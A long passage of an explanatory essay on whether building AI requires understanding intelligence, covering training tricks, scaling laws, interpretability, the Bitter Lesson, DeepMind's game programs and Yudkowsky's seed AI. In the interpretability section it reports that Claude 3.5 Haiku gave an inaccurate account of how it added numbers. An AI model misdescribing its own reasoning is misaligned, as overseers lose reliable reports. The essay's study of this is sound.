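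Copying a brain would be another way to get a mind without explaining it. Whole-brain emulation requires a scanner that can record a brain's cells and connections, a model of how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, and a computer powerful enough to run the model for all the cells at once. The builders would need to understand cells, but not why the whole arrangement can do mathematics, just as a careful copyist can reproduce a book in a foreign language by recognising the letters. In the 2011 debate included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's volume, Hanson, who had studied emulation closely, found it harder to predict when the cell models would be ready than when the scanners would.

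Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need the concept of lift. But a sufficiently exact copy of a bird would fly even if its maker had never heard of lift, and Yudkowsky had already conceded that brain scanning would work in the end. One commenter on his post thought that this set a loose upper limit on when AI would arrive, somewhere in the 2070s. If that is right, not understanding intelligence could delay AI for decades but couldn't prevent it.

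Hanson doubted that there was much to have insights about. "Some systems can just be a mass of details", he wrote under the same post, and the only way to master them is to master the details. He thought anyone relying on future insights should ask how often they occur and how many AI would need, and he didn't find the track record encouraging. Yudkowsky replied that whether short insights exist is a separate question from how soon people will find them.

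Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2011. Hanson said that innovation usually consists of a few good ideas and then a great deal of detail. He had worked in AI for nine years, and recalled older researchers recognising supposedly new architectures as old ones with new names. He also cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who had recently argued, against the linguist Noam Chomsky, that language has no simple, elegant theory. Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky had compared building a mind with building a star. People know why building a star is hard, he said, since it requires gathering an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. They don't know what building a mind requires, so they can't tell whether it is difficult or only confusing.

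Language models support Hanson's view of the finished product, since nobody has reduced their billions of weights to a short theory. But researchers did find a short procedure for setting those weights, so they can grow a mind without the compact account of how it works that Yudkowsky had hoped for.

In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares still maintain that intelligence has general principles. They point out that much the same genes produced brains that could chip handaxes and brains that could design nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own machinery. They also list questions about reasoning that mathematicians have already answered, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. One answer is to write each hypothesis as a computer program and give a program of $k$ binary digits a starting weight of $2^{-k}$. A hypothesis that takes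 ten more digits then starts out 1,024 times less likely. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds simple in English, but a program that specified what a witch is and can do would be extremely long. This is a principle of intelligence, though it doesn't explain how to find good hypotheses quickly.

The practical objection was already familiar by 2012, when LessWrong reposted the 2008 essay as *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. A reader commented, "You can build things you don't understand", and added that people routinely did so in machine learning. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same in their book. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the book, includes the line "engineers failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it."

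Admirers of Yudkowsky's 2007 parable can fairly say that a language model's ability to add does not explain addition, any more than a person's does. If the parable was only a warning against mistaking performance for explanation, it still holds. But Yudkowsky also wrote that "somehow the clever ideas never work", and his example was a machine that reads natural language and downloads facts from the Internet.

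### What the builders had to know

Neural networks needed new ideas as well as faster computers before they worked. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, another entry in the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes some of these ideas. Researchers proposed neural networks in 1943 and first used calculus to adjust the weights of a multilayer network in 1967. The method did not become popular until 1986, and even then networks with many layers were very hard to train.

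One reason is that the numbers inside a neural network can grow enormously from layer to layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Suppose each unit has 100 inputs, and both the inputs and the random starting weights have typical size 1. Some terms are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the total has a typical size of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Each further layer multiplies this by about ten again, so after ten layers the numbers are around $10^{10}$, and the program may crash. Dividing the starting weights by 10 prevents this. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, nobody came up with this kind of scaling until six decades after neural networks were first proposed.

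The signals used in training had the opposite problem and tended to vanish. Early networks passed each total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the standard curve is never more than 1/4. Training works backwards through the layers and multiplies by the slope at each one, so over ten layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most

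$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Researchers eventually replaced the curve with $\max(x, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for every positive number, so units with positive inputs do not weaken the signal.

Both ideas look obvious in hindsight. They concern how networks learn, so a person could understand them perfectly and still have no idea how thinking works. They are closer to what Yudkowsky admired in statistical learning than to a theory of intelligence. Still, builders did have to understand something, and that understanding belongs in $A$ in the sum of human work.

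Yudkowsky could also reply that training is an inefficient substitute for insight. He wrote in 2008 that working without insight makes everything "difficult and tedious and annoying". Training is much less blind than evolution, since calculus shows which way to move every weight at once, whereas evolution tries random changes. But it is very wasteful by human standards. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million, about a hundred thousand times fewer. The comparison favors the child, because children inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped and learn from much besides words. Even so, the gap is so large that today's methods are probably far from the best possible. It's less clear that the improvement would come from a theory of intelligence, since so far the gains in efficiency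 have come largely from modest tricks like the activation function $\max(x, 0)$.

### What builders understand now

Before they train a language model, its builders can forecast one thing about it fairly well, which is its average error in predicting text. They use scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of smaller models. A well-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

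$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the average error, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. $E$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became, because no one can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at about a third, so halving the part of the error that comes from the model's limited size takes about eight times as many weights. OpenAI used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

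With a scaling law, builders can forecast a model's average error without knowing how the network makes its predictions, much as an actuary can forecast how many people in a city will die next year without knowing why any of them will. They cannot work out from the law which abilities come with a given average error, or when the model will do something they did not want.

AI developers admit that they do not fully understand how their models work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that when a model summarises a document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". OpenAI confirmed for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that it could not explain in terms humans understand why its model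 gives particular outputs.

Interpretability researchers have explained some behaviour in detail. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes a December 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce. Language models at the time often ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers had recorded which text most strongly activated each position inside a small version of Llama 3.1 and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was bigger, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those positions, the model answered correctly.

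Another result closely resembles Yudkowsky's parable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. Nobody had programmed either path. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the standard school method. The model had learned to add from text, and its builders found out how only afterwards, in a way that none of the parable's speakers would have called understanding addition.

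Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what was happening inside the model. *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?*, a post by the investment firm SignalFire, cites a *New York Times* article about researchers struggling to map even small parts of AI systems. One of them, a team lead at Google DeepMind, had lost faith in a popular technique after a year of focused work on it.

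For comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares point to Deep Blue, the hand-built program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They say its engineers could have explained exactly what every number inside it meant. They guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. They don't claim to have measured this, and the hundredfold range of their guess mostly reflects how unclear the goal is.

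Complete understanding may not be possible. The review in Understanding AI argues that some systems, including living things, are so complex that nobody will ever fully understand or control them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that ChatGPT could remain hard to understand after decades of study. But they add that people understand fire well enough to use it safely, even though nobody can predict which ember will fly off a burning log. On that view, builders would need to know what a system is trying to achieve and what could change that goal, but not what every weight does. They cannot yet reliably determine either from the weights.

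### What is left of the claim

Companies have not needed to understand intelligence to build any of the AI they have built so far. Someone could still argue that trained models will stall short of the full human range and that only an insight will take them further. That claim would cover only the abilities that models still lack, so it is much smaller than the claims Yudkowsky made in 2007 and Deutsch made in 2012, and it gets harder to defend with every ability that models acquire through training.

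Understanding intelligence would probably make AI cheaper to build, but nobody knows by how much. Small discoveries about training have already made a large difference to the cost, and a good theory might do more. However, a developer with enough money does not have to wait for one.

Understanding matters most for trust, a point Yudkowsky made before training had succeeded. In the dialogue that opens the 2008 post, he says that even if someone could build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict any kind of good outcome. "Any kind" goes too far, because people rely from experience on many things they can't explain, including some medicines and each other. Experience is a reasonable guide as long as the tests resemble real use and people can recover from the failures, but a poor one for a system that will face situations nobody could rehearse, or one powerful enough that its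 first serious failure might be permanent. Even if people could explain such a system, that would only be a start, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, being able to read what is going on inside an AI does not automatically let anyone change it to their liking.

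## The case that general learning replaces written knowledge

Builders who can do without a theory of intelligence still have to get knowledge into the machine, and Turing (1950) proposed a quicker way to do this than having sixty people type for fifty years. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer would need to write only the starting state, a child's mind, and could leave the rest to teaching. Turing guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped this would make a child's mind easy to program. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

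Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would write one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this with evolution but expected it to be faster, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it. He also left open how much to build in at the start. The child could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference and a stock of definitions and established facts, which would make it similar to Cyc.

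Turing saw that rewards and punishments carry very little information. His example was a child learning "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to recite. Its first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Picking one letter out of 26 takes about $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ yes-or-no answers, so a pupil who had to guess the line would need roughly $27 \times 4.7 \approx 127$ answers. Turing imagined every "no" as a blow. The teacher therefore also needed a way to tell the machine things directly. Today's builders use both methods, with text in pretraining and rewards in reinforcement learning.

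### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for letting programs learn their knowledge instead of writing it in by hand. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) found a recurring pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helped at first and satisfied them. Later the program stopped improving, and a simpler method that used far more computing overtook it.

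His cases come from four fields. In chess, Deep Blue relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, programmers spent another twenty years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, but search and self-play won there too. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computing. In computer vision, researchers replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders with networks that learn what to look for.

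Chess is more mixed evidence than Sutton suggests. Programs like Deep Blue scored positions using features that grandmasters had crafted by hand, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Deep Blue won by combining a huge search with a good deal of written knowledge.

Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computing. Over the few years of a typical research project, computers don't change much, so adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to get a better result. Over a longer period the computers change enormously. Suppose that hand-written knowledge helps a program as much as multiplying its computing power by $k$, and that the computing a fixed budget can buy doubles every $T$ years. A rival that uses only the extra computing catches up after

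$$t = T \log_2 k$$

If hand-written knowledge helps a system as much as 32 times more computing power would, and computing power doubles every two years, a general method without that knowledge needs ten years to catch up. Researchers on a three-year project would see their system comfortably outperform the general method and have no reason to doubt their approach.

This calculation assumes that the program with hand-written knowledge gains nothing from faster computers. Sutton concedes that a program could use both hand-written knowledge and more computing power, but he thinks that in practice people who spend time on one neglect the other, and that human knowledge complicates a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply. The chess program Stockfish is a counterexample. It combines a learned scoring rule with a search full of chess-specific shortcuts, and since 2020 it has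 won most of the top computer chess championships, usually ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of AlphaZero's design.

Sutton advises researchers to build in only methods that keep improving as computing grows, and he knows of two, search and learning. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents and let these methods find the representations. Hanson agrees that a mind is mostly a mass of detail, but he inferred that AI builders should highly value the detail people had already written down, whereas Sutton concludes that people should not write it themselves.

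### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind produced the best evidence for Sutton's view with four game-playing programs, each of which used less human knowledge than the one before. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first, AlphaGo. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so a program can't search every possible sequence of moves. AlphaGo narrowed the search with a network that had learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and a second network learned from self-play to predict the winner. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Experts had thought such a result was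 at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020).

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its network takes a position, gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$, and estimates the likely result as $v$, a number between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then explores 1,600 continuations, starting with the moves the network favours and returning more often to those that turn out well. The share of visits that each move receives, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the weights to reduce

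$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. For example, if the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training pushes the network's figure towards 60%. The better network then makes the next search better. EURISKO had needed Lenat to go through its results every morning, but in Go the rules determine who won, so nobody has to check.

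Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-taught program rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later played new ones more often, though it was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing chases that human beginners learn almost at once.

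AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe its successor, MuZero, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. AlphaZero used the rules to work out the board position after each imagined move. MuZero instead turns the current board into a list of numbers, and a learned function computes a new list from that list and a possible move. Another function predicts promising moves and the likely winner from the list. The lists need not correspond to real boards as long as the predictions are accurate, so MuZero in effect learns its own version of the rules.

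| Program | Human knowledge it dropped | What stayed built in | Training time | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Simple hand-designed formulas for judging positions | Rules, human games, hand-chosen board features and move patterns, tree search | Several months for the version that played Lee Sedol | 5–0 against Fan Hui; 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games; every board feature except the stones | Rules, the symmetry of the Go board, a network shaped like the board, tree search | 3 days; 40 days for a larger version | After 3 days, 100–0 against the version that beat Lee; after 40, 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
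| AlphaZero | Go's symmetry; search settings tuned for one game | Rules, a network shaped like the board, tree search, typical number of legal moves, maximum game length | 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 34 for Go | Chess: 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish. Shogi: 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo. Go: 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | The rules, inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, results of real games, a network shaped like the board, tree search | 1 million training steps per board game; 12 hours per Atari video game | Equal to AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly better at Go; beat the previous best program on 42 of 57 Atari games |

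AlphaGo Master is the most informative opponent in the table because it had almost the same design as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and human-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but it lost to AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games.

The training times understate how much computation and practice was involved. In its nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate games, which would have taken a single chip more than five years. It played 44 million games, which would take a person about 5,000 years at one game an hour, day and night.

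DeepMind also trained AlphaZero separately for each game, so learning chess did not improve its shogi. Each $d$ in the sum of human work had shrunk to the effort of supplying a set of rules. That is a small programming job for chess, but nobody can write down the rules of medicine in that way.

### How language models acquired common sense

Ordinary life has no final score either, so self-play could not have taught a program what Cyc's team was trying to type in. Pretraining did. Take the sentences "Anna's train left at nine. She reached the station at ten, so she had missed it." When the model reaches "had", it must assign a probability $p$ to the word that really comes next, and training reduces

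$$-\ln p$$

This penalty is 6.9 if the model gives "missed" a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.7 if it gives 1 in 2. The writer never mentions that trains leave without late passengers, but that fact affects which words are likely to come next, here and in thousands of other stories. A network that represents it therefore makes better predictions. Cyc's staff had been writing down assumptions of this kind by hand.

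A network could also do well here just by learning that "missed" often appears near "train". The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test meant to defeat such tricks. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Changing that one word changes what "it" refers to, and a reader needs to know something about objects and containers to see why.

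In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan and colleagues reported that by 2019, systems built on pretrained language models and trained on similar questions had scored above 90% on the challenge. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88% a year later without such training. One of Kocijan's co-authors was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. These results do not prove that the models have common sense in every respect, and Levesque's test turned out to be easier to beat than he had hoped. But the test covers knowledge that Cyc's supporters thought people would have to supply, and nobody had written rules about trophies or suitcases for these systems.

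### What people still put in

Marcus had also objected to DeepMind's papers describing programs such as AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he replied that the slate was far from blank, since people had designed the tree search and fitted the network to the board. He thought a more general AI would need more built in from the start, and listed ten candidates, including ways of representing objects, causes, places and paths.

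DeepMind's own figures support him on search. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185 with its search. Without it, the rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the original AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. A lead of just 200 points means winning about three games in four, so much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from a procedure that people wrote.

However, tree search belongs in $A$ rather than with knowledge about Go, and DeepMind wrote it once for all the games. Fitting the network to the board also seems to have mattered less than Marcus suggested. When Silver and colleagues replaced AlphaZero's board-shaped representation of chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was a little slower and the final result almost the same. MuZero later did without most of the rules. Language models fit Marcus's list even less well, because their designers build in no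 representation of objects or places, yet the models learn to talk sensibly about both.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI still depended heavily on human ingenuity, which people now applied to designing networks and preparing data. For example, a network for recognising images typically uses convolution, which means applying the same small pattern detector at every point of the picture. Its designers knew that a cat can appear anywhere, so they built the network so that it does not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People also collect and label the images. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including this human work and the electricity. He added that the growth in computing power on which Sutton relied was slowing.

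The AlphaGo Zero experiments show how much design can matter. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a newer kind of layer raised the program's rating by more than 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead would expect to win about 999 games in 1,000. People devised both changes, but neither required any knowledge of Go.

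The need for convolution has also shrunk. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into small squares and fed them to a transformer, the kind of network used for language, which had very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about a million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. This fits Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps most when data and computing are scarce.

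Brooks was right that chips were improving more slowly, but developers made up for it by buying many more of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while doubling every two years would mean growing only about 1.4-fold a year. Much of the increase came from higher spending, which can't rise that fast indefinitely.

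His demand to count the total cost has held up better. Developers pay experts to write questions with model answers, and they buy training environments for particular skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes this as baking the skills in.

### Two mathematical objections

Some critics think that mathematics rules out general learning altogether, and they often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved the version for learning from examples in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and a finite set $Y$ of possible labels, and that some function $f$ gives every input its correct label. A learner sees some of the inputs with their correct labels and must guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over every possible $f$, with each counting equally, its expected error rate on inputs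 it has not seen is

$$1 - \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. This is the same for every learning method, and no better than guessing at random.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the right answers for three of five chess positions, each either won or lost. The other two could be won and won, won and lost, lost and won, or lost and lost, and all four possibilities fit what the learner has seen. Whatever it guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one, for an average of one out of two.

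The theorem rules out a learner that beats its rivals on every conceivable problem, but not one that does well on every problem people care about, because its average includes a vast number of worlds in which there is nothing to learn. With 100 inputs and two labels, there are $2^{100}$ possible functions, each of which can be written as a list of 100 binary digits. There are fewer than $2^{90}$ programs shorter than 90 binary digits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 can be described by a program that short. The rest are close to pure noise. The actual world has patterns that can be learned, such as that unsupported objects fall and that neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours. The theorem also applies to humans, who still learn successfully.

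A learner needs an inductive bias that suits the world, and the dispute is over whether people must supply a different one for each field. A general preference for simple patterns seems to provide much of what is needed. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could also learn from tables of data unrelated to images. They also found that even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

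Sutton credits researchers with much of this. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that nothing in the training procedure itself makes a network generalise well, and that people fiddle with a design until it does. He concedes a lot to Brooks here, though the changes people make again concern how a network learns rather than facts about medicine or law.

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a more ambitious claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, within some length limit, whose behaviour looks human even slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that any fast way of doing this would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly.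 Nearly all experts believe that such problems have no fast general solution. If they are right, the time Dr Ingenia needed would soon become astronomical as the situations got more complex.

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The NP-hard problem involves data of any kind, including deliberately scrambled data, and van Rooij and colleagues assumed without justification that human behaviour can be as hard to learn as the worst of these cases. Solving Sudoku grids of every size is also NP-hard, but people routinely solve the ones in newspapers. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof, because they would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for the particular learner's inductive bias, which could make human behaviour much easier to learn than an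 arbitrary pattern.

Without the missing step, the argument also leads to false conclusions. If we replace "human behaviour" with "handwriting", it implies that no network could learn to read addresses on envelopes, but networks were doing this in the 1990s.

### Sutton against the language models

Many people who build language models think their work follows *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton disagrees. He told Patel that language models use massive computation, as he recommended, but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn what a person would say, whereas he wants machines that act, see what happens and learn from that. He expects such machines to overtake language models, much as AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo. On Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because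 they got a long way by absorbing the internet but the internet is finite.

Patel objected that human text gives a model a good starting point from which it can learn by experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents this, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" because people become attached to it. Patel was not persuaded, and in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) he argued that learning by imitation and learning by reward complement each other.

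Patel's position looks stronger for most tasks, because Go is unusual. Two programs that play Go at random will still finish the game, and one of them will win, so they can learn from the first game. A program that answers questions at random almost never earns a reward. If the right answer is ten words long and the program picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, it will succeed about once in $10^{40}$ attempts. Imitating people lets a model succeed some of the time, and only then can rewards improve it. Sutton argues that when rewards are rare, a learner can predict its long-term success and treat any rise in the prediction as a reward, as a chess player does on winning a piece. That helps once the predictions are somewhat accurate, but a learner that has never succeeded has little to base them on. Sutton also points out that squirrels learn a great deal without going to school, but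 a squirrel, like a child, starts with a brain that evolution has shaped.

Sutton's other complaint applies wherever a model starts. A model's weights normally stop changing when the developer releases it, so it can use notes and earlier messages but does not keep learning as it did during training. Sutton and Javed, who founded a company called Oak Lab to work on this, argue that the world is far too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. An accountant's assistant, for example, has to find out how a particular firm keeps its books and which of its clients pay late. Nobody published that on the internet, so unless the machine can learn it on the job, a person has to supply it for every firm.

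## The seed AI argument

Sutton's ideal machine would keep learning for as long as it ran, but people would still have designed the way it learns. A seed AI would take over that design work too. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

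Good's argument begins with a machine that is already smarter than its builders, so the argument does not help them build that machine. Yudkowsky began with a less capable one. He was writing about "The Art of Seed AIs" by September 1998, and a year later he told a mailing list that he had invented the term. *Re: AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to make new hardware very quickly.

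The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom compared the seed with Turing's child machine, whose architecture stays more or less fixed while it fills up with content. A seed would improve its architecture as well. Bostrom also gave a simple way to think about its speed:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

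Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes almost entirely from people. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which most of it comes from the system itself.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance could fall suddenly if a machine reached human level before it had absorbed what people have written. It could then learn centuries of science in a short time, even if its architecture were hard to improve. Language models absorbed that writing long before they could match an expert, so a future system has less to gain from suddenly reading it.

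### From three billiard balls to its own source code

Yudkowsky published his first full design, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI), in 2001. *Milestones for GISAI*, a message he wrote that August, listed the order in which programmers would have to get things working (Yudkowsky, 2001). They would start with the separate parts, then make the parts produce a single "choreographed" thought. They would choose the thought in advance and debug the machinery until it produced that thought, without writing any special code for it.

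Next the programmers would write a few concepts by hand. One of the first might be "three billiard balls". With it, the AI could recognise three balls in a simulated world, recall an example and apply the idea to what it saw. The programmers would add "four", then "three sets of four", then try to write "number". After that they would delete the concept of three billiard balls and put the AI in a simulated world where that concept was obvious and useful, to see whether the AI could form it on its own. If it could, they would repeat the test with "three", and eventually with "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult.

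Cyc's staff wrote concepts by hand to keep in the system. Yudkowsky's programmers would also write concepts by hand, such as "three", but only to test the machinery for concepts, and would then discard them. They would need only enough examples for that test, however many subjects the AI went on to learn.

Meanwhile, the program would modify its own rules of thumb, as EURISKO had. Yudkowsky called this unintelligent self-modification. In a second stage, the AI would use its intelligence to understand its design and rewrite itself in machine code. From then on, the work would look "more like teaching and less like programming". People would tell the AI whatever they knew or it asked about, and train it especially in design. Yudkowsky thought this last stage might need more human input than the others but still go faster, because explaining something to a machine that understands is quicker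 than programming it in.

The timing of the self-redesign is awkward, because an AI that is not yet clever cannot do much to make itself cleverer. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called this a chicken-and-egg limit. A young AI would have to work on small parts of itself, with programmers supplying a clear measure of success for each part. He described four levels of skill:

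1. The AI can make code run faster without changing what it does, as ordinary compilers (programs that translate source code for the machine) already do.
2. It can see that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose.
3. It can connect a measure such as "how quickly does the right concept come to mind?" with particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones.
4. It understands how the whole design produces intelligence, and can add something new to it.

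An AI that could invent algorithms would not necessarily invent good ones, and for a long time its programmers would be better at it. But Yudkowsky thought an AI might overtake them at programming before its general intelligence reached the human level. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people evolved to see and hear but have no sense organ for code. An AI's designers could give it a built-in sense for the structure of programs.

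If this works, the human cost of knowledge stops growing with the number of domains. In the sum from the start of the report, the $d$ terms disappear, and what remains is

$$H = A + T$$

where $T$ is the work of teaching the seed until it can learn from books, data and practice by itself. The machine still has to learn medicine and accounting separately, so its own work does go on growing. But suppose the first domain takes it $L$ hours, and each later one takes only a fraction $r$ of the time of the one before, because the machine keeps getting better at learning. Then any number of domains take at most

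$$L + rL + r^2L + \dots = \frac{L}{1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the total time is ten times that of the first domain. In practice, the time per domain would not shrink indefinitely, since a drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year however intelligent its designer is.

Only the second half of this calculation depends on a machine that redesigns itself. Any machine that could read and practise without help would remove the $d$ terms, even if its architecture never changed. Self-redesign makes $A$ smaller, because the builders have to write only the first version.

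### How much the designers must still understand

Yudkowsky did not expect $A$ to be much smaller. In February 2002 he guessed that building a seed would be 80% building general intelligence, 10% making it improve itself and 10% making it friendly to people. If so, giving up on self-improvement altogether would save only a tenth of the work. In *Levels of Organization*, he wrote that seed AI does not avoid the challenge of general intelligence, and that self-improvement is something a working seed makes possible, "not a cheap way to achieve AI."

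He also did not think intelligence rested on one key idea. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for a single principle that would explain intelligence the way an equation explains the orbits of planets. He thought a mind was more like a body, which stops working without a heart rather than becoming slightly less efficient. Most of the paper therefore describes the parts a mind needs, from senses and concepts up to deliberate reasoning, and the seed would have to contain a crude version of every one. The original seed argument is thus a version of the view that intelligence must be understood first, since the designers would need to know how minds work, even if they didn't need to know medicine.

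Critics had a name for the hope that a program could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely. They called it the bootstrap fallacy, as Hall recounts in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, and they could point to half a century of failed attempts. Programs of this kind typically found a number of improvements and then ran out. Yudkowsky's explanation was that one improvement has to reveal enough others. Suppose every change the programmers make leads the AI to find $k$ further changes on average, each of which leads to $k$ more. The total number of changes is then

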